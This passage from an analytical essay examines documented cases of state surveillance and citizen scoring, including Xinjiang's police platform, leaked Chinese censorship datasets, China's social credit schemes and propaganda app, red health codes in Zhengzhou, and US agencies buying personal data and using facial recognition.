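A second case shows how much authority a flag could have. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) recounts what Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, told Dake Kang of the Associated Press. The platform flagged her in 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he looked her up and saw her name. An officer then told her to sign a confession but didn't say what she had done, and she went to a camp. People carried out every step after the flag, but none of them seems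 to have felt able to question it.

### Did human checks make any difference?

Inkyfada's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) is an English translation of a leaked document covering 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. In those seven days, the platform flagged 24,412 people there, about one in 400 of the roughly 10 million residents. The document belongs to the China Cables, a set of classified papers that an exiled Uyghur, Asiye Abdulaheb, passed on from an anonymous source. The Chinese government called the papers "pure fabrication and fake news", according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them.

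| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | Under 2% |

No row lists people whom officers checked and cleared, so anyone cleared must be among the last 419. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone on the list deserved detention. This seems right if the 5,508 were people they wanted to detain but could not, which would bring the total to 90 percent. The officials' list of problems supports that reading. Some people had moved away, some used phones registered to others, and some had died and someone else was using their documents. The region's leaders treated these cases as "hidden dangers" and told local forces to keep looking.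 A later order, Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), required people to be checked one by one and the results reported within three days.

Faced with the calibration dilemma from the earlier models, Xinjiang's leaders chose the loose setting, which flags more innocent people, and used it to make arrests. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the regional government, told Kang that the leaders would rather seize thousands of innocent people than let one criminal go. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect mass false positives to create new enemies, and that may have happened in Xinjiang. But the government has kept control of the region, so a ruler with enough police and camps can apparently stay in power despite many wrongful arrests.

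An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas at one stage led officers to detain drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later, tired officials stopped marking people as suspicious. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and record that everything was fine if he said yes. Lian's work on enforcement predicts this kind of shirking, which happened here under a system that also scored officials on their performance.

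### The people behind the platform

Even with automation, the platform needed an enormous staff. According to Kang, workers wired up more than 7,000 police outposts and the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers. Human Rights Watch found that from 2014 the authorities also sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families at home. That is one visitor for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, not counting the new police. The Stasi had one employee or informer for every 57 East Germans, though the comparison is rough because the visitors may not all have served at the same time.

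Neighbours also had to help with the surveillance. In 2017 an official told Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in the regional capital Urumqi, to collect information on everyone in her building. Sidik saw the official click a button labelled "Push Alert", which filled the screen with the names of people the police would detain and interrogate. Attendance at her compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony later fell from 400 to just over 100.

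Kang's evidence includes more than 20,000 emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software, he reports, powered the platform. Government contracts list CETC as the supplier, so Landasoft was probably responsible for only part of it. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) explains that an intermediary provided the Landasoft files and that reporters checked phone numbers and other details against public records. Superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", but the emails show engineers hurrying to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly classed as high-risk.

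A hacked archive helps show how many detentions the platform accounts for. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) analyses tens of thousands of files that an anonymous hacker took from police computers in two counties. They include personal data on about 286,000 people in Konasheher county, nearly everyone who lived there. Over 12 percent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in some kind of detention in 2017 and 2018. Adrian Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a Washington think tank, and Beijing has imposed sanctions on him, so readers have good reason to want outside checks. He compared ID numbers, camera data and satellite images, and journalists from more than a dozen news organisations did their own checks. Zenz admits that someone could plant forgeries among real documents to discredit research, but he told DW that so many images of this kind would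 be very hard to fake.

ICIJ reports that the platform recommended at least 10,000 people in the county for detention or a closer look, and about 23,000 were in detention. If 10,000 is close to the full number, most detainees got there some other way, perhaps through quotas, old police records or informers.

Phone searches had a similarly low yield. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months, an average of about nine times each. They were looking for any of 50,000 files on a master list. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860, and 57 percent of the matching files were ordinary religious material, according to the extract in China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*. Gizmodo adds that 4 percent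 contained calls for violence. The searches were a very poor way to find terrorists, but they would certainly have taught people to be careful about what they kept on their phones.

### What language models have been shown to do

Most of the Xinjiang evidence dates from 2017 and 2018, before language models could do much. The newer evidence, about what governments and their suppliers are building now, is thinner.

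The best-known example is a dataset found on an unsecured server in China. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reported in March 2025 that the dataset held 133,000 examples for a language model to sort by political sensitivity, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police extorting businesspeople. The server belonged to the technology company Baidu, but there is no evidence that Baidu helped make the system. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examined the instructions that went with the dataset. When someone pastes them into a Chinese language model along with a news article, the model sorts the article into one of 38 categories.

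So the method works, and at the prices in the first section it would cost very little to run. But Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) points out that nobody knows exactly where the dataset came from. It could be part of a live government system, or a contractor's trial that never found a buyer. The dataset's categories also include culture and sport, which suggests its makers wanted to monitor public opinion generally as well as find posts to delete.

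Other documents are clearer evidence that the censors use AI, though not necessarily language models. Xiao (2025), in *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history*, draws on hundreds of pages leaked to the Australian broadcaster ABC. They describe how censors keep references to the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre off the Chinese internet. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that the Communist Party now uses language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it starts. Part of the study tests what Chinese models will say about images, which does not show how the police use the models. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, a translation of an official guide, shows the government openly encouraging its offices at every level to use AI models for purposes that include more effective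 surveillance. The guide also warns them not to adopt models indiscriminately, which suggests that some already do.

The GoLaxy files describe a more ambitious operation and are harder to judge. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, compiled 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the company's database holds about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, along with profiles of 24,000 civic organisations. The named clients include a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese army. If the records are real, GoLaxy has collected extensive data on people the Chinese government doesn't rule. The documents also describe tools for manipulating opinion around elections, but GoLaxy's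 own description of these tools isn't evidence that they changed anyone's mind in Taiwan.

GoLaxy is part of a large industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how for-profit companies have become part of censorship, surveillance and propaganda in China. Their involvement probably makes the tools better, but it also means that much of the evidence about the tools is advertising.

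AI companies have another source of evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users who wanted help with code and sales pitches for a tool that would search Western social media for protests and report them to Chinese security agencies. In October it described a user who wanted a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. Neither request shows that the police had a working system. But in a case from February 2026, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a covert campaign against critics abroad. OpenAI matched some of the activities in the reports to real posts online, so the campaign did exist, although it seems to have relied mostly on other tools and a large staff.

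### Informers or algorithms?

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that surveillance in China depends mainly on the organisation of the Communist Party, and that outsiders pay too much attention to the technology. Police, party committees, employers, universities and neighbourhood officials share the work, so no single secret police force becomes powerful enough to threaten the leaders. From local records, Pei estimates that about 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 10 to 16 million people, act as informers. The Stasi's unofficial collaborators made up about 1.2 percent of East Germany's population. In Pei's view, cameras and software have made an existing system more effective and would achieve much less without it.

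The Xinjiang case supports Pei's point about enforcement, since the platform's flags would have been useless without the officers and neighbours who acted on them. The Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province whose land local officials seized, are a more recent example from outside the region. Kang reports that the authorities receive their train tickets, hotel bookings, messages and calls, and that more than a dozen cameras surround their house. When they try to go to Beijing to complain, men usually arrive to stop them, often before they have left. But they reached the national complaints office in 2023, and Yang Guoliang's wife later got as far as the leadership compound. According to papers in the criminal case against the family, the police spent about $37,000 on stopping their petitions. At the prices given earlier, that would pay for a state to read everything 10 million people write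 and say over almost two days.

Pei's argument is weaker on detection. No neighbour could have reported that Ms. T had received four calls from abroad, or how many seconds each one lasted. The censorship dataset also suggests that work that once needed thousands of human readers may soon need very few. Pei's evidence comes largely from the years before language models, so it can't show how many informers a government would still want once software reads everyone's messages. My guess is the same as Pei's for the people who knock on doors, but much lower for those who only pass on gossip.

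Camera counts are a poor measure of Chinese surveillance, though news reports often use them. Human Rights Watch cites figures from the market research firm IHS Markit, which put the number of cameras in China at 176 million in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020. Both totals include cameras in private spaces. Kang reports that analysts now estimate one camera for every two people, or about 700 million. These counts don't show how many cameras the police can access or how well they work. A former officer in Xinjiang found, when he checked people's ID cards, that cameras there often misidentified them.

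### Moscow and Tehran

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, Konstantin Kotov. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Glukhin said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had found him, but he could not prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because the Russian government had not explicitly denied using facial recognition or explained how else the police identified him so quickly. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, though Russia had already left its jurisdiction.

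In 2023 the news agency Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters besides Glukhin. Cameras suit this kind of repression well because a protest involves relatively few people, the police often have their pictures, and a few arrests can frighten many others.

Iran has used similar tools on a much larger group, women who do not cover their hair. In April 2023 the police began texting the owners of cars in which cameras had recorded unveiled women. By mid-June they had sent almost a million warnings and confiscated about 2,000 cars, according to police figures. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that an app called Nazer let approved citizens, as well as police, report the number plate of a vehicle carrying an unveiled woman, and the owner would then receive a warning.

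This is close to the scenario in which citizens enforce the rules on each other, yet many women in Tehran continued to go out with their hair uncovered. In December 2024 the government put a harsher dress-code law on hold. The state could identify offenders easily, but it did not have the police, courts or political support to punish so many of them. The difference from Moscow seems to be mostly the number of offenders, since surveillance helps most against a small group whose behaviour has not yet become normal.

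### Systems for sale

The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, argues that China is the only non-democracy with enough computing power, data and AI expertise to build these surveillance systems by itself. Other governments buy the technology. Chinese companies have sold it to Iran and Russia, according to Kang, and Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent more than $350 million on Chinese "safe city" systems, according to research cited by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Statistical studies are needed to determine whether these purchases keep rulers in power.

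China was once a customer too. Kang reports that classified blueprints, which a whistleblower took out of the country, show that IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system from 2009. Three outside experts judged the blueprints authentic. Kang also reports that Landasoft sold IBM's police software before copying it. IBM says that it followed all relevant laws and that any such dealings are long past.

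The clearest recent evidence of exports is a leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for filtering and monitoring internet traffic. In September 2025 a group that included Amnesty International published its analysis of more than 100,000 documents, in which Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar appear as customers. Because the leak includes source code and work logs as well as marketing material, it is good evidence that engineers installed and maintained these systems. But the systems mainly inspect and block traffic, and do not need a language model.

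Pei doubts that China can export its whole system, because a buyer gets the equipment without the party organisation that makes it effective. Procurement notices similarly record equipment but not how it is used. A notice from January 2020 recorded that CETC had built a nearly $43 million version of the Xinjiang platform in Yinchuan, a city in another region with a large Muslim population, but Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there used it.

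### Why the evidence is lopsided

Leaked files come from places where security was poor or someone was brave enough to leak them. Most of those from Xinjiang cover a few counties during the worst years of the crackdown. Zenz notes that in October 2019 the regional authorities ordered officials to move local files to secure or offline systems and to remove evidence of people's detention status. The shortage of later files is therefore little evidence of whether the surveillance has eased.

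The AI companies' reports have a different gap, because they cover only people who were careless enough to discuss state surveillance with an American chatbot. A police department that runs a Chinese model on its own computers would never appear in them, so the number of cases OpenAI finds doesn't show how common the practice is.

Exaggeration is easier to predict, because suppliers want contracts, local officials want credit, and governments want people to feel watched. Abliz told Kang that technology companies had assured the Xinjiang government their software was perfect, a claim he called a myth. Human rights groups and journalists also have reasons to emphasise the most frightening examples, although the groups behind the Xinjiang investigations were fairly careful to state what they could not verify.

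Failures are the hardest thing to find because nobody advertises them. Outsiders know about Landasoft's bug only because someone leaked the engineers' emails, and about the officials who faked their home checks only because one of them talked. Neither failure showed up in the platform's own statistics, where a faked check would have looked the same as a real one.

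## Case studies of citizen scores and loyalty apps in China

China's citizen scores are easier to study than its police databases because officials publicise the blacklists and rewards, which influence only people who know about them. But the name "social credit system" covers several separate schemes, which complicates research. These include blacklists, regulatory records and local scoring pilots meant to reward "trustworthy" conduct. *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (Creemers, 2018) describes an ecosystem of initiatives run by central and local bodies, some of them private, rather than a single system.

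Foreign accounts often merge two parts of that system with a company's customer score:

| | Sesame Credit | Court blacklist | Rongcheng's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba | Supreme People's Court | A city government |
| Data | Payments, purchases, personal details, contacts | Refusal to obey a court ruling | Fines, awards, volunteering |
| Form | Score from 350 to 950 | On the list or off it | 1,000 points to start with |
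| Consequences | Rentals without a deposit | Travel bans and public shaming | Cheaper heating, better loan terms |
| Reach | Alipay users who opt in | 14.5 million people by July 2019 | About 740,000 adults in 2018 |

### Sesame Credit

Ant launched Sesame Credit in January 2015 for users of its payment app, Alipay. People with high scores could rent a bicycle or book a hotel room without a deposit, while those with low scores usually just had to pay one.

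The Extra Credits video had some basis in fact. The company's technology director told the magazine *Caixin* in 2015 that someone who played video games for ten hours a day might count as idle, while someone who often bought nappies was probably a parent and so more responsible. Ant also counted a user's relationships as one of five kinds of information behind the score. But nobody has shown that Ant lowered anyone's score for political posts, and the map of friends who drag a score down seems to have been invented for the video.

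The central bank had told eight companies, including one owned by Ant, to prepare to issue personal credit reports. In 2017 it declined to license any of them, partly because a company that sells things to people has a conflict of interest when it rates them. Sesame Credit continued as a customer scheme.

The central bank, the People's Bank of China, also keeps an ordinary loan register, which has become more lenient. Under its notice on repairing credit records, *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), the register stopped showing overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each from 2020 to 2025 if people repaid them by the end of March 2026.

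### The court blacklist

Most of the punishments that foreigners associate with a low score come from a list of people who have defied a court. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, explains that the Supreme People's Court launched the list in 2013 and publishes names and partly hidden identity card numbers. People on the list can't buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. Enforcing the ban doesn't require AI, since airlines and railways only have to check an identity number against the list.

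By July 2019 the bans had blocked the purchase of about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). China Daily (2018) reported that 2.46 million people had complied by May 2018, out of 10.59 million people and companies that the courts had listed. Some of them would have paid anyway, and other debtors may have paid to stay off the list, so the figure doesn't measure how many debts the blacklist recovered.

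The list shrank in 2024 for the first time in ten years, as more people cleared their names than joined it, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). Courts added 2.46 million defaulters that year, 23.4 percent fewer than in 2023, according to Global Times' *China reports strengthened crackdown on telecom fraud, corruption, and crimes against minors*. The list shrank another 5.2 percent in 2025.

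A court official told Cao that this was a "positive signal" about enforcement and social credit. But according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), courts no longer list debtors who really have no assets, and they give a grace period to those who are willing and may be able to pay. These policies could explain at least part of the list's decline, even if debtors have not become more honest.

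People also get around the bans. Cao describes a debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, who illegally bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and took 25 trips abroad. The court had frozen his bank account, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the messaging and payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him, but his case suggests that debtors can evade much of the system by using a relative's bank card.

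The blacklist can also hurt critics of the authorities, even though it doesn't measure political views. In 2017, Liu Hu, a journalist who had written about official corruption, found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket. He had lost a defamation case, and a court had blacklisted him for failing to comply with the judgment. Anyone who can win a defamation suit against a journalist might be able to use the list in this way.

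### Asking the neighbours to help

Shaming is an official part of the policy. In August 2026 courts in Jiangxi province published the details of 132 defaulters in an online notice, *集中曝光132人！江西多地法院发布失信被执行人名单* (2026). The courts asked readers whether they recognised anybody and told them to urge those people to pay. In 2019 the high court of Hebei province tested a WeChat feature that showed users which debtors were within 500 metres of them.

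The Hebei map is the nearest real equivalent to the video's map of disloyal friends, and it relies on the same unpaid help from acquaintances. But the courts want its users to press debtors for money that a judge has ruled they owe. Many people who would do that would not help punish a friend for a political joke, so success with debtors would be weak evidence that the method could enforce loyalty.

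### Local points systems

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, scored its ordinary residents. Simina Mistreanu, a journalist who reported from the city in 2018, found that every adult started with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket deducted 5 points, and a city-level award, for example for a heroic act, added 30. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) notes that officials listed Rongcheng among the main success stories of social credit.

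Some neighbourhoods in Rongcheng added their own penalties for conduct such as spreading religion illegally or defaming people online. The resulting score, which mixed traffic tickets with speech and religion, resembles the combined score in Tirole's model. However, most of the points concerned everyday conduct, and no published evidence shows that the score turned strangers against dissenters.

In 2010, an earlier and more openly political pilot in Suining, a county in Jiangsu, graded residents and deducted points from those who petitioned higher authorities in ways that officials disliked. Chinese newspapers compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers issued during the Second World War, and the scheme did not survive in that form.

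The central government has since restricted local scores. In 2019 its planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them, and Rongcheng later made participation voluntary. The game in the video changes in the opposite direction, from voluntary to compulsory.

### How the single score became common knowledge

The story of a single national score grew out of real announcements. In June 2014 the government published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020, and Ant launched its numerical score seven months later. In October 2015 a blog post from the American Civil Liberties Union treated the two as one scheme, and the Extra Credits video appeared in December. In later retellings, the plan's 2020 deadline became the date on which every citizen would receive a compulsory score. In 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, warned in a speech about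 an Orwellian "social credit score". The "unified social credit code" that China gave every company may have added to the confusion, but it is a registration number.

Scholars repeated the story too. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, from April 2019, describes a national database that lists every citizen's social credit information. Three months later, *Global AI Ethics* (2019) corrected the record, explaining that there was no unified national score and that the data officials evaluated did not involve facial recognition or AI.

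The correction has spread more slowly than the original story. In September 2026, *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* ("China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"), an article for a Ukrainian television channel (Nesterenko, 2026), still described cameras, bank records and online behaviour feeding one giant database used to judge every citizen. The idea has also influenced law in the European Union, which now bans some forms of social scoring.

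Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, checked Chinese documents to see who could no longer fly or take trains under rules announced in 2018. People were banned for specific acts rather than on the basis of a score, mostly for defying courts, committing financial offences or misbehaving while travelling, for example by smoking on a train.

Severin Engelmann and colleagues analysed 194,829 records of behaviour and 942 reports about citizens from official social credit websites in 2019. The websites defined bad behaviour clearly, usually as a breach of a specific rule, but were vague about good behaviour. This is a serious defect in a game because players can't learn how to win.

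*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, which Vincent Brussee co-wrote for the Berlin research institute MERICS, also reports that China's more invasive security platforms advanced quickly and with far fewer limits than social credit. People who looked for the surveillance state in social credit were therefore looking in the wrong place. The police platform in Xinjiang, for example, helped send people to camps without giving them a public score.

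Social credit can still be harmful. Creemers, who did much to correct the myth, thought its basic aim was to monitor people and organisations "in order to automatically confront them with the consequences of their actions" (quoted in AcaWiki's *China's Social Credit System*). Cheung and Chen are more critical in *From Datafication to Data State*. They see social credit as part of a form of government that can monitor, evaluate and control people so thoroughly that they have little room to defend their autonomy, and they object that it judges people's actions out of context.

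The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the government by its plans or by what it has built. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, finds that the party's vision for the technology often clashed with the reality of implementing it.

### What Beijing wants from social credit

The government's stated aim is to make people and companies keep their promises. *The social credit system*, a MERICS interview about Creemers's work, traces the policy to China's move from a planned to a market economy, when the courts and regulators were too weak to deter people from breaking the law. Social credit was meant to reinforce existing laws. Surveys have found that many Chinese people approve of it, although *Global AI Ethics* notes that few blacklisted people's accounts exist.

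Recent social credit policy is mostly about business. On 31 March 2025 the party and the government issued new guidelines, which Backer (2025) calls the first significant general statement on social credit from such a high level since 2014. According to China's State Council, the guidelines contain 23 measures, cover "all types of entities" and are meant to create a unified national market. Interesse explains in *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that companies classed as seriously dishonest lose access to government funds, tax incentives and the securities market. In 2026 the government announced a common framework for evaluating companies, partly to help small businesses borrow (Xinhua, *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation*, 2026).

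A national social credit law has stalled. The government published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, still marked it "not yet enacted" on its page *Social Credit System Development Law* in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's plan for the year, lists 15 bills under review and 19 new ones, none of them on social credit. Social credit is also missing from the list of bills in preparation, which does include the healthy development of AI. The blacklists don't depend on this law, but a government in a hurry to score every citizen would probably have given it a higher priority.

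### The study app

The Chinese Communist Party launched its own loyalty game, an app called Xuexi Qiangguo, in January 2019. The name means "study to make China strong" and puns on the surname of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The China Media Project reports that a research centre inside the party's propaganda department designed and built the app.

Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos of Xi's speeches, sharing material and answering quizzes on Communist heroes. In an early version, reading one article was worth 0.1 points, according to PeerJ's *Gamification of control*. The prizes are modest. Diggit Magazine's *The Digital Little Red Book* mentions free mobile data, and Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that users might one day be able to exchange points for pastries or tablets.

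Pressure at work probably motivates users more than small rewards do, since few people would spend hours on political speeches for a pastry. Actipedia's *Xuexi Qiangguo*, a repost of an essay from the app's first months, describes a user who would have ranked last in their party branch with 30 points a day and felt obliged to earn the daily maximum of 66. After complaints, the government hid users' scores from one another and lowered the maximum.

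According to the *Xuexi Qiangguo* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, many state companies and public offices kept their high points quotas, so employees needed more time to reach them under the lower maximum. The rankings returned in April with a new national table.

The app is good evidence that rankings can make colleagues push each other to perform loyalty, but weaker evidence that rankings would work on a whole population. The people under most pressure were party members and public employees, whose superiors could already affect their careers. Someone who runs a noodle stall, for example, is not ranked in a party branch.

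It is harder to tell whether the app persuaded anyone, because none of these studies measured users' opinions before and after they used it. Interviews with 28 active users found seven motives: compliance, status, help with work, general information, entertainment, patriotism and learning. Patriotism and learning suggest that some people took the content seriously, but people who already agree with the party are also more likely to enjoy its app.

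A high score is not reliable evidence of loyalty, because it might come from a believer, a nervous employee or a script running unattended. Programmers published free scripts, including TechXueXi, that automatically opened the articles, played the videos and answered the quizzes. It is unclear how many people cheated, but AI agents that can operate a phone will make it easier.

This matters less if the party mainly wants obedience. An employee who installs a script to meet a quota still shows that he takes the quota seriously. Like the crude propaganda that Huang studied, the app can also display the party's power even if people don't read it.

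The app can also be used directly for surveillance. Liang finds in *The Platformization of Propaganda* that it constantly rates and ranks its users while largely limiting them to learning information and taking tests. The wiki cites research by the Open Technology Fund and Cure53, the company that reverse-engineered the Xinjiang police app. They reported that this app gives the Chinese government access to all the data on Android phones. If that is right, the data might be much more useful to the police than the score.

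### Red codes in Zhengzhou

For several years, the most effective digital control on ordinary people in China was a health app. During the pandemic, the colour of a pass on each person's phone determined whether they could enter public places. According to Sixth Tone, a red code was meant for people with Covid and their close contacts.

In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Investors said they had lost billions of dollars in a suspected fraud, and some planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*). In June their COVID health codes began to turn red. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that some people arrived with green codes, which turned red after the holders were identified as depositors with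 grievances.

China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that customers complained online and to journalists. The city's discipline inspectors opened an investigation and found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Two senior officials in the city's Covid command had made the decision: Feng Xianbin, from the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and Zhang Linlin, head of the city's Communist Youth League. Feng and Zhang told three others to carry it out. The authorities punished all five, including an executive of a big-data company, according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022).

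Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that more depositors had red codes in early July, after the punishments. Many said that their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, which would not happen if the codes reflected real infections. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes attacked them. Officials announced the first repayments the next day.

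This is close to a real-life version of Tirole's combined score. A guard who turned away someone with a red code did not need to dislike protesters, or even know about them, because he thought the person might be infectious. The officials did not need AI either, only a list of depositors, access to the code system and a few people willing to follow instructions.

The method also had the weakness that Tirole's model predicts, since a red code stops working as a health warning once people know that officials assign it for other reasons. Depositors could discover the misuse by comparing phones. A single target would find it much harder to prove, as the human rights lawyer Xie Yang found in late 2021, when his code turned red as he was about to visit a jailed activist's mother. The Zhengzhou scandal therefore doesn't show that officials usually get caught.

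### Venezuela's app and card

Venezuela similarly repurposed VenApp, which people had used to report power cuts and water leaks. After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, President Nicolás Maduro told supporters to use it to report protesters. Apple and Google soon removed it from their app stores. The government arrested around 2,000 people after the election, but nobody has established how many arrests began with a report on the app. VenApp's users resembled Orwell's amateur spies more than players of a game, because they received no points and had to decide to inform on someone.

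Venezuela's "fatherland card" comes closer to rewarding loyalty. In 2018 Reuters reported that the card's database, which the Chinese company ZTE helped to build, recorded party membership and whether each holder had voted. Venezuelans used the card to get subsidised food and other benefits. It may put more pressure on people than Rongcheng's points did, because people who need the food can understand the risk of appearing disloyal without seeing a score.

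### Which parts of the game exist

The video's game has real counterparts, but they belong to different organisations and mostly serve other purposes:

| Part of the game | Closest real version | Status in China |
|---|---|---|
| One public score for every citizen | Rongcheng's points | Never built nationally |
| Points lost for political behaviour | Suining's grades | Tried and dropped |
| Friends' disloyalty lowers a score | Sesame Credit's use of relationships | Never built as a political rule |
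| Map of people to avoid | Hebei's map of nearby debtors | Tested, for debt |
| Travel limits | Court blacklist | Exists, mainly for people who defy courts |
| Points for reading party news | Xuexi Qiangguo | Exists, mainly for party members and public employees |

AI could make it easier to join China's separate rating systems together. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned in an October 2026 study that detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could turn ratings from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), Lin also noted that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour and that different agencies run separate systems. Lin's example of current practice, however, is a platform in Anhui province that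 identifies poor people who may qualify for welfare.

Technology is probably no longer the main obstacle to a national citizen score. Language models could do the scoring cheaply, and the government already runs identity checks, a national blacklist and a ranked propaganda app. The government would still have to make its agencies share their data and then defend the result in public. Suining and Zhengzhou both provoked an outcry when people saw a political use for a score or code that was supposed to measure something else. The party may also see little need to turn scoring into a national game when its police can watch the people who worry it without telling them their score.

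## Records of AI surveillance in democracies

Police in a democracy can also watch the people who worry them without giving anyone a score. Private companies record where people go and what they read, and some will sell those records to the government, which gives police a source of data the Stasi lacked. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where leaks, lawsuits and public-records requests have revealed much about how the surveillance works.

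### Records for sale

When a phone app shows an ad, it often sends the phone's advertising number and location to companies bidding for the space. Some of these companies keep the data and sell it to data brokers. Anyone with the data can usually identify a phone's owner from the address where the phone spends every night, even without a name.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a record of someone's past movements from a phone company. A 1986 law also stops phone and internet companies from simply handing customer records to the government. Neither rule clearly covers brokers who sell the same kind of information, so agencies have bought it without a warrant.

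Officials have confirmed that US agencies buy personal data. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in June 2023, acknowledged that data on the open market includes sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the National Security Agency admitted buying some records of Americans' internet use. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2023 that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when they used purchased location data, and that one employee had used it to track coworkers.

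These documents establish that agencies buy the data, but not that any agency has used AI to turn it into a file on every American. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, warns that AI could assemble scattered records "into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". If an agency condensed a month of records on each of 340 million Americans to 20,000 tokens per person, a small model could read all of them for about $680,000 at the prices given earlier. Buying the records and matching them to the right people would probably cost far more.

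### Immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has gone further than most American agencies in giving officers such tools. Its app Mobile Fortify, which the technology news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025, lets an officer scan someone's face with a phone and compare it with government photographs. According to a Homeland Security document that the site published later that year, people could not decline a scan, and the government would keep photographs from the scans for 15 years, including those of citizens.

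The app makes mistakes. According to testimony in an Oregon case, reported by 404 Media in January 2026, it gave two different names for the same woman. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his committee that a match was "definitive" and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. If this opponent's account of the policy is accurate, American officers are in much the same position as the pharmacist's boss in Xinjiang, who stopped doubting the system once he saw her name on the screen.

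ICE is also linking databases. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps it choose whom to deport and track each case. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. According to 404 Media, some of the addresses come from the federal health department. In 2025 ICE also asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge declined to stop this data sharing in May. Another judge blocked it in November as probably unlawful, but ICE already had the addresses.

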